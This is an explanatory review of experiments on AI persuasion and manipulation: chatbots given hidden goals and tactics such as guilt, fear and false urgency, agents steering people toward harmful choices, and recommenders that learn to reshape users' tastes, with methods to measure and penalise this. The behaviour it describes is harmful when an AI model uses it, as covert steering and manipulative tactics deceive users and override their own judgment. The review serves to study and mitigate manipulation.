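One reading of these results is that people heard relevant facts, often for the first time, and changed their opinions accordingly. This fits the findings that chatbots lost much of their effect without facts and that opponents, who may have known least about the other side's case, moved the most. In *Just the Facts*, a chatbot told to inform people about their conspiracy theory lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one told to persuade them.

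On the other reading, the chatbots were steering people, because the researchers had chosen the outcome before the conversation began and the model picked whatever claims served it. Rand points out that even accurate claims can mislead by leaving things out. People were also poor at spotting inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

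The judge's average belief stayed the same whichever tests the prosecutor chose. Likewise, people who knew that a chatbot was partisan and accurately expected what it would argue would not, on average, have moved toward its side. But Trump voters moved toward Harris and Harris voters moved toward Trump. Either they failed to allow for the chatbot's one-sidedness, or they had underestimated the case for the candidate they opposed. The second is quite plausible for people who mostly hear their own side, and moving would then be a sensible correction.

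Telling people about a chatbot's persuasive aim doesn't establish whether it manipulated them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosures on 1,500 people discussing British policies and found that revealing persuasive intent reduced persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, a similar disclosure made no detectable difference, though the study could reliably detect only losses of at least 6 or 7 points. Even where disclosure reduces persuasion, people may be discounting good evidence along with bad, and they still don't learn what the chatbot left out.

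### Putting the missing facts back

Most persuasion trials compare a one-sided chat with an unrelated one, which measures only the total effect. A better experiment would add a condition that supplies the omitted facts. Suppose support for a policy averages 50 after an unrelated chat, 60 after a chat that gives only true facts in the policy's favour, and 54 after a chat that adds the strongest true facts against it. Being better informed then accounts for 4 of the 10 points, and the selection of facts accounts for the other 6.

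Someone has to decide which facts belong in the complete set, as with full disclosure by the prosecutor. People may not agree on that list for a disputed policy, though a chatbot arguing for the other side could present its best case.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid 2,922 people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either favourable to it or balanced. The favourable version left people 0.168 standard deviations more positive about social media than the balanced one, and more than half of that difference (0.101) remained three weeks later. This comparison directly estimates the effect of the slant. But no group discussed something else, so the study doesn't show how much people learned from the balanced version. The chatbots also wrote their own replies, so the two versions may have differed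 in tone as well as in the facts they gave.

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 31 percent of people changed their opinion after talking to a balanced chatbot, which did not push them toward a chosen side, and 59 percent did after talking to one that always disagreed with them. The study had only 83 participants across three groups, so the 28-point gap could plausibly be as small as 3 points or as large as 53.

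Another approach is to correct the false claims afterwards and see which opinions survive. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, with people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by a similar amount, 12.1 points, when it argued against. The people who had heard the case for the theory then learned that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started.

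In a later experiment with newer models, corrections again reversed the effect of arguing for a theory, but preserved the effect of arguing against one. This is what one would expect if arguing for a theory worked through false claims and arguing against one worked mostly through true claims. But the correction was itself a persuasive conversation, which may be why belief fell below its starting point. The extra fall could also be reasonable, since learning that the case for a theory relied on made-up claims is some evidence against the theory.

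Correcting false claims cannot undo a misleading selection of true ones. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate information, the share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent. Its persuasive effect fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, partly because it no longer argued for the theory in about 15 percent of conversations. In the conversations where it still did, 64 percent of the original effect remained. Fact-checking had rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so the chatbot was mostly leading people to wrong conclusions with claims that were mostly true. The experiment had no condition that restored the omitted facts, so it could not show how much of the remaining effect came from selection.

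### Eight weeks of everyday use

Velez and colleagues' main experiment tested influence that people might not notice. They built a general-purpose chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Everyone else used an unmodified version, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

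The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the quiet persuasion had an effect of about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant, and the open conversation had an effect of about 21. Four in ten people in the quiet group never saw basic income mentioned. Among those the chatbot reached with its arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

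Timing explains some of the gap. The survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while people in the quiet group may have seen their last argument weeks earlier. If the open conversation's effect had faded as GPT-4o's did in the British study, it would have been about 0.14 standard deviations after a month. The quiet arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words naming basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

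If manipulation is hidden influence, the quiet chatbot is the clearest case of it in these trials, but it had by far the smallest effect. Its influence wasn't completely hidden, since its users were slightly more likely than the control group to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

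## Google DeepMind's experiments on harmful manipulation

The political trials mostly measured how far chatbots moved people's opinions, not how often the chatbots used manipulative tactics. In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published nine experiments that measured both, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each person made a decision about a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. About two-thirds of them first discussed it with Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side.

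### Two chatbots and a set of cards

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the tactics group, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it using specific manipulative tactics. In the goal-only group, the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and it was instructed not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The card group had no contact with the model and instead turned over cards with short, ready-made arguments, which also favoured one side.

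In the policy experiments, people answered questions about proposals such as letting police use live facial recognition in public. In the investment experiments, they divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they compared two supplements, for example a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves three in ten users groggy and a slower one with few side effects. The researchers invented the funds and supplements, so nobody had an opinion about them beforehand.

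Participants gave a rating or allocation from 0 to 100 before and after the chat or the cards. The researchers counted a belief as flipped if someone who began on the opposite side crossed the midpoint. They counted it as strengthened if someone who began neutral or on the same side moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. A move from 49 to 51 could therefore count as a change, while a move from 60 to 79 could not.

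The participants could then back their decision with money. In the policy experiments, they could give up part of a bonus of about $3 to support a campaign group. In the health experiments, they could trade part of their bonus for a trial supply of the supplement. In the investment experiments, they received an extra dollar, or a similar sum in local currency, which they could keep or invest in the strategy they had chosen. In each domain, they could also commit for free, by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. The researchers explained afterwards that none of the campaign groups or investments was real.

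These measures show influence but not necessarily harm, and the researchers deliberately kept the stakes far below the "significant harm" that European law requires. Investing the dollar was often a sensible choice. According to its description, the steady fund might gain about 8 percent in a good year and lose about 2 percent in a bad one. Under the payout rules, a gain above 5 percent doubled the dollar and a loss of 2 percent left it intact, so choosing the steady fund carried little risk. As defined, the measure also counts anyone who invested, whichever fund the chatbot had promoted.

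### Counting tactics

Two years earlier, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguished the harm in the process of manipulation from the harm in its outcome. Even rational persuasion can cause harm, as when someone follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal and nobody knows the child is allergic to an ingredient. They admit that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". For example, a fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame a client about their body in the same conversation.

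The 2026 experiments measure the process by counting tactics. With advice from outside experts, the researchers chose eight from the earlier taxonomy:

- appeals to guilt
- exaggerated appeals to fear
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- maligning another group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around someone
- casting doubt on someone's own perception

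A second language model checked every reply from the policy conversations for these tactics. At least one appeared in 30.3 percent of replies in the tactics group and 8.8 percent in the goal-only group. Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common.

The goal-only group therefore encountered some manipulation too. Every conversation had at least five exchanges. If tactics appeared independently in each reply, about 37 percent of people in the goal-only group would have encountered at least one within five replies, compared with about 84 percent in the tactics group. Tactics probably clustered in some conversations, which would lower both figures.

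The judge was 95 percent accurate on clear examples that experts had labelled. Its error rates imply that it wrongly flagged nearly 5 percent of the clean examples. A similar rate in the experiment would account for about half of the 8.8 percent. But the judge flagged only 1.9 percent of replies in simulated conversations where the model just had to help someone decide, so its false-alarm rate on ordinary replies is probably lower.

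Borderline replies are much harder to judge, and on a set of them the judge agreed with lay readers only 57 percent of the time. Experts who looked at a small sample agreed with the judge at 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and their agreement with the lay readers was slightly below 0. Some disagreement is inevitable, because deciding whether an appeal to fear is exaggerated requires a view of how large the danger is. The rates of 30.3 and 8.8 percent are good evidence that the instruction increased the use of tactics, but the exact figures depend on how the judge classifies borderline replies.

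### Odds ratios and percentage points

Akbulut and colleagues report outcomes as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When the supplier's message raised A's share from 30 to 45 orders in 100, the odds ratio was

(0.45 / 0.55) / (0.30 / 0.70) = 1.9

The odds ratio of 1.9 expresses the same result as the 15-point effect on a different scale. The agent became 1.5 times as likely to pick A, not 1.9 times, because the share rose from 30 percent to 45. An odds ratio of 1.9 could also describe a rise from 2 percent to just under 4, or from 50 percent to 66, so readers can tell little about how many choices changed unless they know the starting share.

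The shares below come from the study's raw counts. In each pair of odds ratios, the first compares the tactics group with the cards, and the second compares the goal-only group with the cards.

| Outcome | Tactics | Goal only | Cards | Odds ratios |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 56% | 55% | 47% | 1.46, 1.39 |
| Policy: flipped belief | 49% | 46% | 31% | 2.10, 1.83 |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% | 1.34, 1.25 |
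| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% | 1.25, 1.25 |
| Investment: strengthened belief | 49% | 42% | 17% | 4.76, 3.53 |
| Investment: flipped belief | 65% | 62% | 35% | 3.44, 3.05 |
| Investment: asked for adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% | 1.20, 1.16 |
| Investment: invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% | 1.52, 1.38 |
| Health: strengthened belief | 59% | 50% | 58% | 1.04, 0.73 |
| Health: flipped belief | 55% | 41% | 46% | 1.42, 0.79 |
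| Health: asked for adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% | 1.07, 1.05 |
| Health: paid for trial | 11% | 10% | 10% | 1.16, 1.02 |

In the goal-only group, the odds ratio was 1.25 for both policy petitions and donations, but signatures rose by about 5 percentage points and donations by less than 3. The rise in donations could be due to chance. Investing the bonus was the only measure involving money that clearly changed.

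### Did the tactics help?

More than three times as many replies contained tactics in the tactics group as in the goal-only group, but the two groups' outcomes differed significantly on only three of the twelve measures. Strengthened beliefs were more common in the tactics group for investments (49 percent against 42) and health (59 against 50), as were flipped beliefs for health (55 against 41). The researchers conclude that using more tactics doesn't necessarily make manipulation more successful.

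The tactics may still have had an effect. The tactics group had the higher figure on all twelve measures, though on some by only a fraction of a point. The six belief measures come from separate sets of people, so if the instruction made no difference, the tactics group would lead on all six only about one time in 64. For flipped beliefs about policy, the tactics group led by 3 or 4 points, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 2 points behind to 10 points ahead. The true effect could therefore be large enough to matter in a close vote.

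The three exceptions aren't good evidence that tactics work, either. The researchers had checked their judge only on policy conversations, so they counted tactics only there, and nobody knows how much more the tactics chatbot manipulated people than the goal-only chatbot did in the investment and health experiments. In the health experiments, people also rated the goal-only chatbot lower on a five-point scale, giving it 2.78 for knowledge and 2.71 for helpfulness, compared with 3.32 and 3.16 for the tactics chatbot. In the policy experiments, the two chatbots' ratings were almost identical. The tactics chatbot may therefore have done better in the health experiments because the other chatbot seemed less knowledgeable and helpful, rather than because it used guilt or fear.

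Akbulut and colleagues also looked for links between individual tactics and outcomes. People changed their beliefs more often when the chatbot maligned a group or cast doubt on their surroundings, and less often when it appealed to fear or guilt. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the tactics, so a model may have appealed to guilt because the person was already resisting.

Suppose there are 100 persuadable people and 100 stubborn ones. Without an appeal to guilt, 60 percent of the persuadable people and 10 percent of the stubborn ones would change their minds. An appeal to guilt raises both rates by 10 percentage points. The model uses guilt on 10 persuadable people and 60 stubborn ones, and 19 of those 70 change their minds (27 percent), compared with 58 of the other 130 (45 percent). Guilt would look counterproductive even though it made both groups more likely to change their minds.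 The same problem could make maligning look effective if the model used it mainly on people who already shared the prejudice. The published correlations are also not corrected for the number of tests.

The outcome measures also count honest persuasion, and the investment results may come partly from people learning more. The researchers suggest that talking to the model helped people engage with the technical details, and the political trials suggest that chatbots persuade by supplying a lot of information. If someone moves money to the steady fund because they finally understand diversification, the study records the same flipped belief as it would if the chatbot had frightened them into moving it.

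### Compared with one-sided cards

The cards were themselves persuasive messages. In the policy experiments, people had to turn over six cards that all supported or all opposed the proposal. In the investment experiments, they saw three arguments for one fund and three against the other. The odds ratios therefore compare a one-sided conversation with one-sided text, and neither group shows what people would have chosen without persuasion.

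Suppose supplier A gets 30 orders in 100 when buyers see no message, 40 when they see a biased leaflet, and 45 when they see the seller's message. The odds ratio for the seller's message is 1.9 compared with no message, but only 1.2 compared with the leaflet. If the leaflet led to 48 orders, the second ratio would fall to 0.9, and the seller's message would seem to discourage buyers even though it still led to 15 more orders than no message.

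Something like this may have happened in the health experiments, where the cards flipped 46 percent of beliefs, compared with 31 percent for policy and 35 percent for investments. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, with headings such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!" and "An absolute powerhouse". The reviewers were invented, so the baseline without AI manipulation was itself misleading. Google DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the AI was least effective on health. That is true relative to the cards, but it doesn't show that people are harder to manipulate about their health.

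Some policy cards might also have contained tactics. One card used in India warned that reclassifying gig workers as employees "could wipe out livelihoods for millions". A strict judge might call that an exaggerated appeal to fear, but the reported tactic rates cover only the model's replies.

The experiments needed at least two more groups. One would have rated the same question twice with no persuasion in between, to show how many people near the midpoint cross it anyway. The other would have talked to a chatbot instructed to be balanced, to separate the effect of having a conversation from the effect of hearing one side. The researchers used a balanced chatbot in their simulated conversations, but not with human participants.

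The comparison between countries is weaker still. Akbulut and colleagues found that, on policy and health, people in India made monetary and in-principle commitments more often than people in the other two countries, but strengthened their beliefs less often. They sensibly recommend testing manipulation separately in each place because of such differences. But their tests pooled all three experimental groups, including the people who only read cards, so a country where people donate more to any cause would stand out even if the chatbot had no effect there. The policies also differed, since only Indian participants considered farm subsidies or a national minimum wage.

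The choice of comparison matters because Google uses this work to judge whether its models are dangerous. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for capabilities that could cause severe harm. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, the framework focuses on outcomes, and the manipulation threshold is exploratory. A model that constantly used guilt and fear but changed few minds would look safer if judged by outcomes than by how often it used those tactics. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, again assesses harmful manipulation.

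King describes the experiments as a validated toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world", but cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Google has released the materials, so other researchers could add the missing groups.

### Agents with a hidden motive

An earlier trial did give its control group a chatbot. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to rate four options for a hypothetical user, discuss them with an agent based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rate them again. Each person did this for three purchases or three emotional problems. One option suited the user best, and the researchers designed the other three to be harmful. When the user wanted a fitness tracker, for example, one harmful option was over budget and another was suspiciously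 cheap, with few or no reviews. For emotional problems, the harmful options were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

The neutral agent had instructions to serve the user. The manipulative agent had a points system that gave it 100 points for steering the person to a particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and none for the best one. Another version had the same hidden incentive and a list of tactics from psychology, including guilt trips, charm and false urgency. The researchers counted a harmful shift when someone moved from the best option to a bad one, or from one bad option to another:

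| Decision | Neutral agent | Hidden motive | Hidden motive and tactics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives the first two purchase figures as 35.8 and 62.3 percent, but the effect size it reports is consistent with the figures in the table.

Whether the effect was larger for purchases or for emotional problems also depends on the scale. Compared with the neutral agent, the agent with only a hidden motive increased harmful shifts by 33 percentage points for purchases and 30 for emotional problems, but the odds ratio was 4.0 for purchases and 5.0 for emotional problems. The order reverses because harmful shifts with the neutral agent were rarer for emotional problems.

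The neutral agent makes this a better comparison than the cards, because everyone had a conversation. The trial also had a stated standard for a bad choice. A tracker over the user's budget fails the user's own requirements, whereas the DeepMind participants chose between policies, funds and supplements with no agreed right answer. Each group had only about 40 people, and the main tests treat one person's three decisions as if they came from three people. But the gap for purchases would still be about three standard errors if each person counted only once.

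The list of tactics made no detectable difference, as in most of the DeepMind comparisons. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. But their simpler manipulative agent also had instructions to consider the weak points in a person's personality before choosing a strategy, so it may have found many of the same tactics without the list. They counted tactics only for the agent with the list. The comparison is also imprecise, since for purchases the list could have added up to 11 points or taken away up to 15.

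The list of tactics may have made the agent's hidden motive easier to notice. When people described their overall impressions of the purchase conversations, 29 percent of those who met the agent with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13 percent for the agent without them and none for the neutral agent. The first two percentages represent only 11 and 5 people, so the difference between the two manipulative agents could be due to chance. Most people in both of those groups still called their agent helpful.

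The trial can't show how much of the harm came from manipulative tactics, because an agent with a different goal also presents different facts. For example, the neutral agent might have mentioned that the cheap tracker had hardly any reviews, while the manipulative agent might have left that out.

### The same facts, with and without tactics

To isolate the effect of the tactics, a researcher would have to hold the facts constant. For each policy, the chatbot would draw on a fixed list of accurate claims, each with several versions. A plain version might state that facial recognition has led to the arrest of innocent people. A guilt version would add that anyone who supports it shares the blame. A placebo version would instead add a neutral sentence of the same length, for the same reason that the medical questions needed a paraphrase. The researcher would randomly assign each person to read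 the guilt version or the placebo.

The difference between those two groups estimates the effect of the guilt appeal. In the supplier example, suppose the agent picks A in 30 of 100 orders with no message, 43 with the facts and neutral padding, and 48 with the same facts and a guilt appeal. The facts and padding then account for 13 of the 18 extra orders, and the guilt appeal accounts for the other 5.

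One experiment could test several tactics at once if a separate coin toss decided whether each participant met each tactic. About half of the participants would meet any given tactic, whatever else they read, so the researcher could use the same participants for every comparison. This would also remove the problem with the DeepMind correlations, because the choice of tactics wouldn't depend on how stubborn a participant was.

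This comparison is harder in live conversation because once someone objects to a guilt appeal, the chatbot has to answer the objection, and the conversations with and without the appeal no longer contain the same facts. One solution is to randomise a single reply and measure the person's belief immediately afterwards, but that would miss any effect that builds up over several exchanges.

Some tactics can't be added while keeping the facts the same. A false promise or an invented deadline is a new claim, so it should be compared with a truthful statement about the same benefit or deadline. The result then measures the effect of the falsehood. Even a guilt appeal may lead people to infer that wrongful arrests are more common than the text stated, so the researcher should also ask those people what they believe about the facts, as with the surgeon's patients.

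The experiment would also have to be large. If about 45 percent of people would change their minds anyway, reliably detecting an increase of 4 percentage points takes about 2,400 people in each group. For the measure of flipped beliefs, the DeepMind policy experiments had just over 500 people in each chatbot group, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 9 points.

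## Recommender systems that change what users want

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products to show someone, usually to maximize clicks or viewing time. Each recommendation may have only a slight influence, but over years the system may change what the person likes. In earlier cases, we could judge a system by the person's own wishes, but that standard doesn't work if the system has changed those wishes. A shopping agent that buys the experts' pick for someone who distrusts experts fails the standard. But a video site that gives someone a taste for celebrity feuds and then shows them feuds all day meets it, because the person now wants to watch them.

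*Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that clicks are a poor guide to what people want, even before their tastes change. Someone may watch a video because it caught their eye, without preferring it to the alternatives, and a system that records only behaviour can't distinguish this from a real preference. The paper cites an experiment on digital addiction in which 78 percent of participants set binding limits on their own use and kept them through the final weeks. A system that learned only from their clicks would not have detected that they wanted to limit their use.

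*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the gradual reshaping of tastes "preference laundering". The system's objectives become part of what the user wants, so the system can pursue them while appearing to serve the user.

### When changing someone pays

Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains that a site may have more content for them, and that people with strong tastes may click more than people with mild ones. A system that maximises engagement over many recommendations can therefore gain by first moving people toward tastes that are easier to satisfy. YouTube and Meta have both worked on training recommenders with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise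 a cumulative score.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he rates it −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one +100. Three recommendations therefore score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises the total of Bob's ratings over three or more steps will convert him without anyone having programmed it to do so.

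A system that optimised only the next recommendation would not try to change what Bob wants. But it would also favour clickbait, which gets immediate clicks while eroding the user's trust over time. Reducing clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The 2024 paper concludes that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

There is little direct evidence of how often real recommenders change tastes in this way. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues noted that platforms had taken deliberate steps to demote angry posts and clickbait. One would expect this if their systems had learned to promote such content, but supply and demand could also explain it. Outsiders can rarely check. Twitter, for example, published parts of its algorithm but not the trained weights that researchers would need to test it.

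### Predicting where tastes would have gone

The 2022 paper proposes comparing a user's tastes under a recommender with the tastes the same user would have developed under a reference policy, another rule for choosing what to show. Tastes can't be observed directly, so the method infers them from choices. It assumes that the more someone likes an item, the more likely they are to pick it from the list shown. A neural network takes a history of lists and choices and estimates the tastes that would best explain the next choice.

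The researchers predict the effect of a new recommender by using the network as a simulated user. The recommender offers a list, the network draws a choice based on its estimate of the user's tastes, the simulation adds that choice to the history, and the cycle repeats. Running the same simulation with the reference policy predicts how the user's tastes would otherwise have changed. The main reference is a recommender that shows items at random, and the researchers call the changes under it "natural preference shifts". They also use a cruder reference, the user's initial tastes.

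They then compare the two courses using the items that the user picked under the new recommender:

departure = Σ (value of the item by the user's actual tastes − value of the same item by the reference tastes)

Suppose a user picks ten feud clips and values each at 0.9, but would have valued each at 0.2 after a period of random recommendations. The departure is 10 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 7. The measure ignores any change in taste that doesn't affect the value of the items picked. For example, a new passion for opera wouldn't add to the departure if the user never picked any opera.

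To penalise departures, the researchers train the recommender to maximise the sum of three scores, which value the picked items by the user's actual tastes (engagement), initial tastes and reference tastes.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because the test requires knowing users' true tastes. They represented tastes as directions on a circle. All users' tastes started near 130 degrees. Users chose most predictably when their tastes were at 270 degrees, with a smaller peak at 80. Predictable users were easier to keep engaged, and users' tastes drifted toward whatever promised them more satisfaction. The long-run recommender drove nearly everyone's tastes into one small region, and the short-sighted one did so less strongly. Under random recommendations, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted toward the opposite peak.

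| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by reference tastes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement by leading people to pick items that had no value by their initial tastes and negative value by their reference tastes. The penalty reversed this, but engagement fell 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper calls this drop slight, though it might matter to a company that sells advertising. The researchers trained the penalised system to maximise the total on which it scored highly, so the high total shows that the training worked but doesn't show that users were better off.

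The figures in the table were calculated from the simulated users' true tastes, which a real company wouldn't have. When the researchers used the network's estimates instead, the penalised systems still scored higher than the unpenalised ones. But for the unpenalised long-run recommender, the estimated value by reference tastes was 2.05, when the true value was −1.09. A company that relied on the network would have concluded that the reference versions of its users were fairly happy with what it showed them.

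Real users may be harder to predict. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their tastes from changing. A network that treated every ignored item as disliked would estimate their tastes incorrectly. People's choices also vary from day to day without outside influence, so detecting a small shift in taste would take many choices. And existing users have already used a recommender, so predictions that start from their current tastes leave out any influence it has already had. For these users, the 2022 paper proposes a second network that estimates their initial tastes from later choices, which adds another source of error.

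### What makes the reference course natural?

The ideal reference in the 2022 paper is how a user's preferences would develop if they knew about all the available content and chose freely among it. Random recommendations only approximate this, and they depend on the content on the site. If creators have filled the site with feud clips because an earlier recommender promoted them, a random selection will be full of feud clips too.

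The random recommender in the simulation also moved people, but in a different direction. If the circle had represented political views, a system that stayed close to the reference would have moved its users toward one side. Carroll and colleagues raised this problem in 2023, noting that the natural course might make people more left-wing, more right-wing or more polarised, so calling it safe conceals a value judgement.

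The absence of a recommender could also mean random items, posts in order of date, a rival's system or no platform at all. Suppose feuds make up 40 percent of someone's viewing after a year with a recommender. If the share would have been 30 percent with random clips, 15 percent with clips in date order and 5 percent if they had used only other media, the recommender added 10, 25 or 35 percentage points, depending on the comparison. The method can estimate each figure, but it can't determine which one measures wrongful influence.

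A departure from the natural course may also be an improvement, as when a recommender introduces someone to mathematics. The 2022 paper allows for this by treating departures as a reason to investigate, not as proof of harm.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting influence by capping both the total departure from a reference course and the change in any single step. It suggests measuring the distance with Jensen-Shannon divergence, as Yang and colleagues did for the medical questions. It also holds that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development, so the same shift might be ordinary in a teenager and alarming in a pensioner. The caps allow some change of any kind, good or bad, over a set period. If the platform resets the baseline to the user's current tastes at the start of each period, small permitted shifts can add up. A system allowed to raise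 the share of feuds by 5 points a year could raise it by 30 points in six years.

### Rewarding one path and ignoring the other

Another approach leaves the user's tastes out of the calculation that rewards the system. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to show how a system's decision affects other variables and, eventually, its score. For a simple video site, there are two paths:

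- recommendation → clicks
- recommendation → tastes → clicks

The first path covers how well a clip suits people's existing tastes. The second means the site may gain by changing those tastes. The paper calls this an instrumental control incentive. A diagram allows such an incentive over a variable exactly when arrows lead from the decision through that variable to the score.

The designer marks tastes as a delicate state, meaning something that is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. It may be impossible, or unethical, to rank people's political views from best to worst, for example. The designer then chooses a default action, works out what people's tastes would have been after it, and scores every other action as if they had those tastes:

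path-specific score = clicks if the system takes the action but tastes develop as they would under the default

Suppose a site can show 100 people either gardening clips or feud clips for two days. Gardening clips leave their tastes unchanged, but one feud clip gives them a taste for feuds by the next day.

| Clips shown | Clicks on day 1 | Clicks on day 2, unchanged tastes | Clicks on day 2, taste for feuds |
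|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gardening | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Feuds | 40 | 40 | 80 |

An ordinary system shows feuds because they get 40 + 80 = 120 clicks, while gardening gets 50 + 50 = 100. Compared with gardening, feuds lose 20 clicks on the direct path but gain 40 through changed tastes. The path-specific score, with gardening as the default, counts only the direct path. Feuds then score 40 + 40 = 80 against gardening's 100, so a system using this score shows gardening.

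However, the result depends on the default. If the default is to show feuds, perhaps because the site already does, the calculation assumes that everyone has a taste for them on day 2. Gardening then scores 50 + 30 = 80 and feuds score 40 + 80 = 120. Farquhar and colleagues recommend taking the default from a trustworthy policy, but choosing one raises the same difficulty as choosing a natural course. If simulating such a policy is impractical, they suggest using a rule for how tastes normally develop, or holding tastes at their current values.

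The path-specific score can also be impossible to measure. The site could estimate the 40 clicks for feuds on day 2 by showing feud clips to people who had watched gardening the day before, but only if the first clip affects the next day's clicks through tastes alone. Suppose people also learn from the first feud clip who is quarrelling, and this knowledge both leads to more clicks and helps create the taste for feuds. The site would then need people who have the knowledge but not the taste it produces, and an experiment can't create them. The authors acknowledge that effects over several steps generally require a simulation or extra assumptions.

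Ignoring the path through tastes is different from keeping tastes fixed. In a small test, an agent could take a long route to an ice cream for a reward of 1, or push a person into a river and take a short route for a reward of 10. An ordinary agent pushed the person. An agent with a path-specific objective took the long route, but if the person was already in the river by accident, it took the short one. Similarly, a recommender with this objective could show feuds to people who had picked up the taste elsewhere, but it would gain nothing by spreading that taste. By contrast, the penalised recommender in the 2022 experiment is rewarded for items that suit people's earlier tastes, so it may gain by preserving those tastes.

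### Influence without an incentive

Removing the incentive to change people doesn't stop a system from changing them. Suppose 55 people in 100 would click on a feud clip with their current tastes. The path-specific score for feuds is then 55 + 55 = 110, which is higher than the 100 for gardening. The system shows feuds because people already like them, and people acquire the stronger taste anyway. Farquhar and colleagues describe a more worrying version, in which the content someone finds most interesting would also radicalise them.

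The method therefore protects only states that the researchers call stable, which accidental influence seldom damages. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face pressure from many directions, but admit that stability is hard to prove.

Their simulated recommender had ten types of user and ten types of article, and users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender caused more because it kept showing people the same topics. These results follow partly from the assumption that seeing a topic always increases interest in it, whereas real people also get bored.

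Indifference has another drawback. Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that an objective of this kind removes a system's incentive to influence a person's instructions but gives it no incentive to inform that person properly.

### Defining manipulation by incentives

Incentive, intent and covertness, three of the four features that Carroll and colleagues discussed in 2023, can be combined into a definition. A system manipulates someone if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change them, and does so covertly. Because of the words "as if", the definition requires no claim about what the system thinks or feels.

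An incentive to change tastes doesn't show that a system is pursuing that change, because a badly trained system may never act on it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system appears to be planning its influence on someone if it adapts its behaviour to maintain or increase that influence. A designer could test for this by retraining the system in a simulation where recommendations no longer affect tastes. In the first version of the video example, the ordinary system would switch from feuds to gardening, because feuds would now get only 80 clicks. So it had been showing feuds for their effect on tastes. In the version where 55 people click on feuds from the start, it would show feuds either way, so the test gives no evidence that it was pursuing a change in tastes.

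Covertness is harder to use as a criterion. Few people understand how a recommender works, so almost every recommender might count as covert. It is also unclear whether, for the influence not to be covert, people would have to know that a system is choosing for them, what it maximises, or how it affects them in particular.

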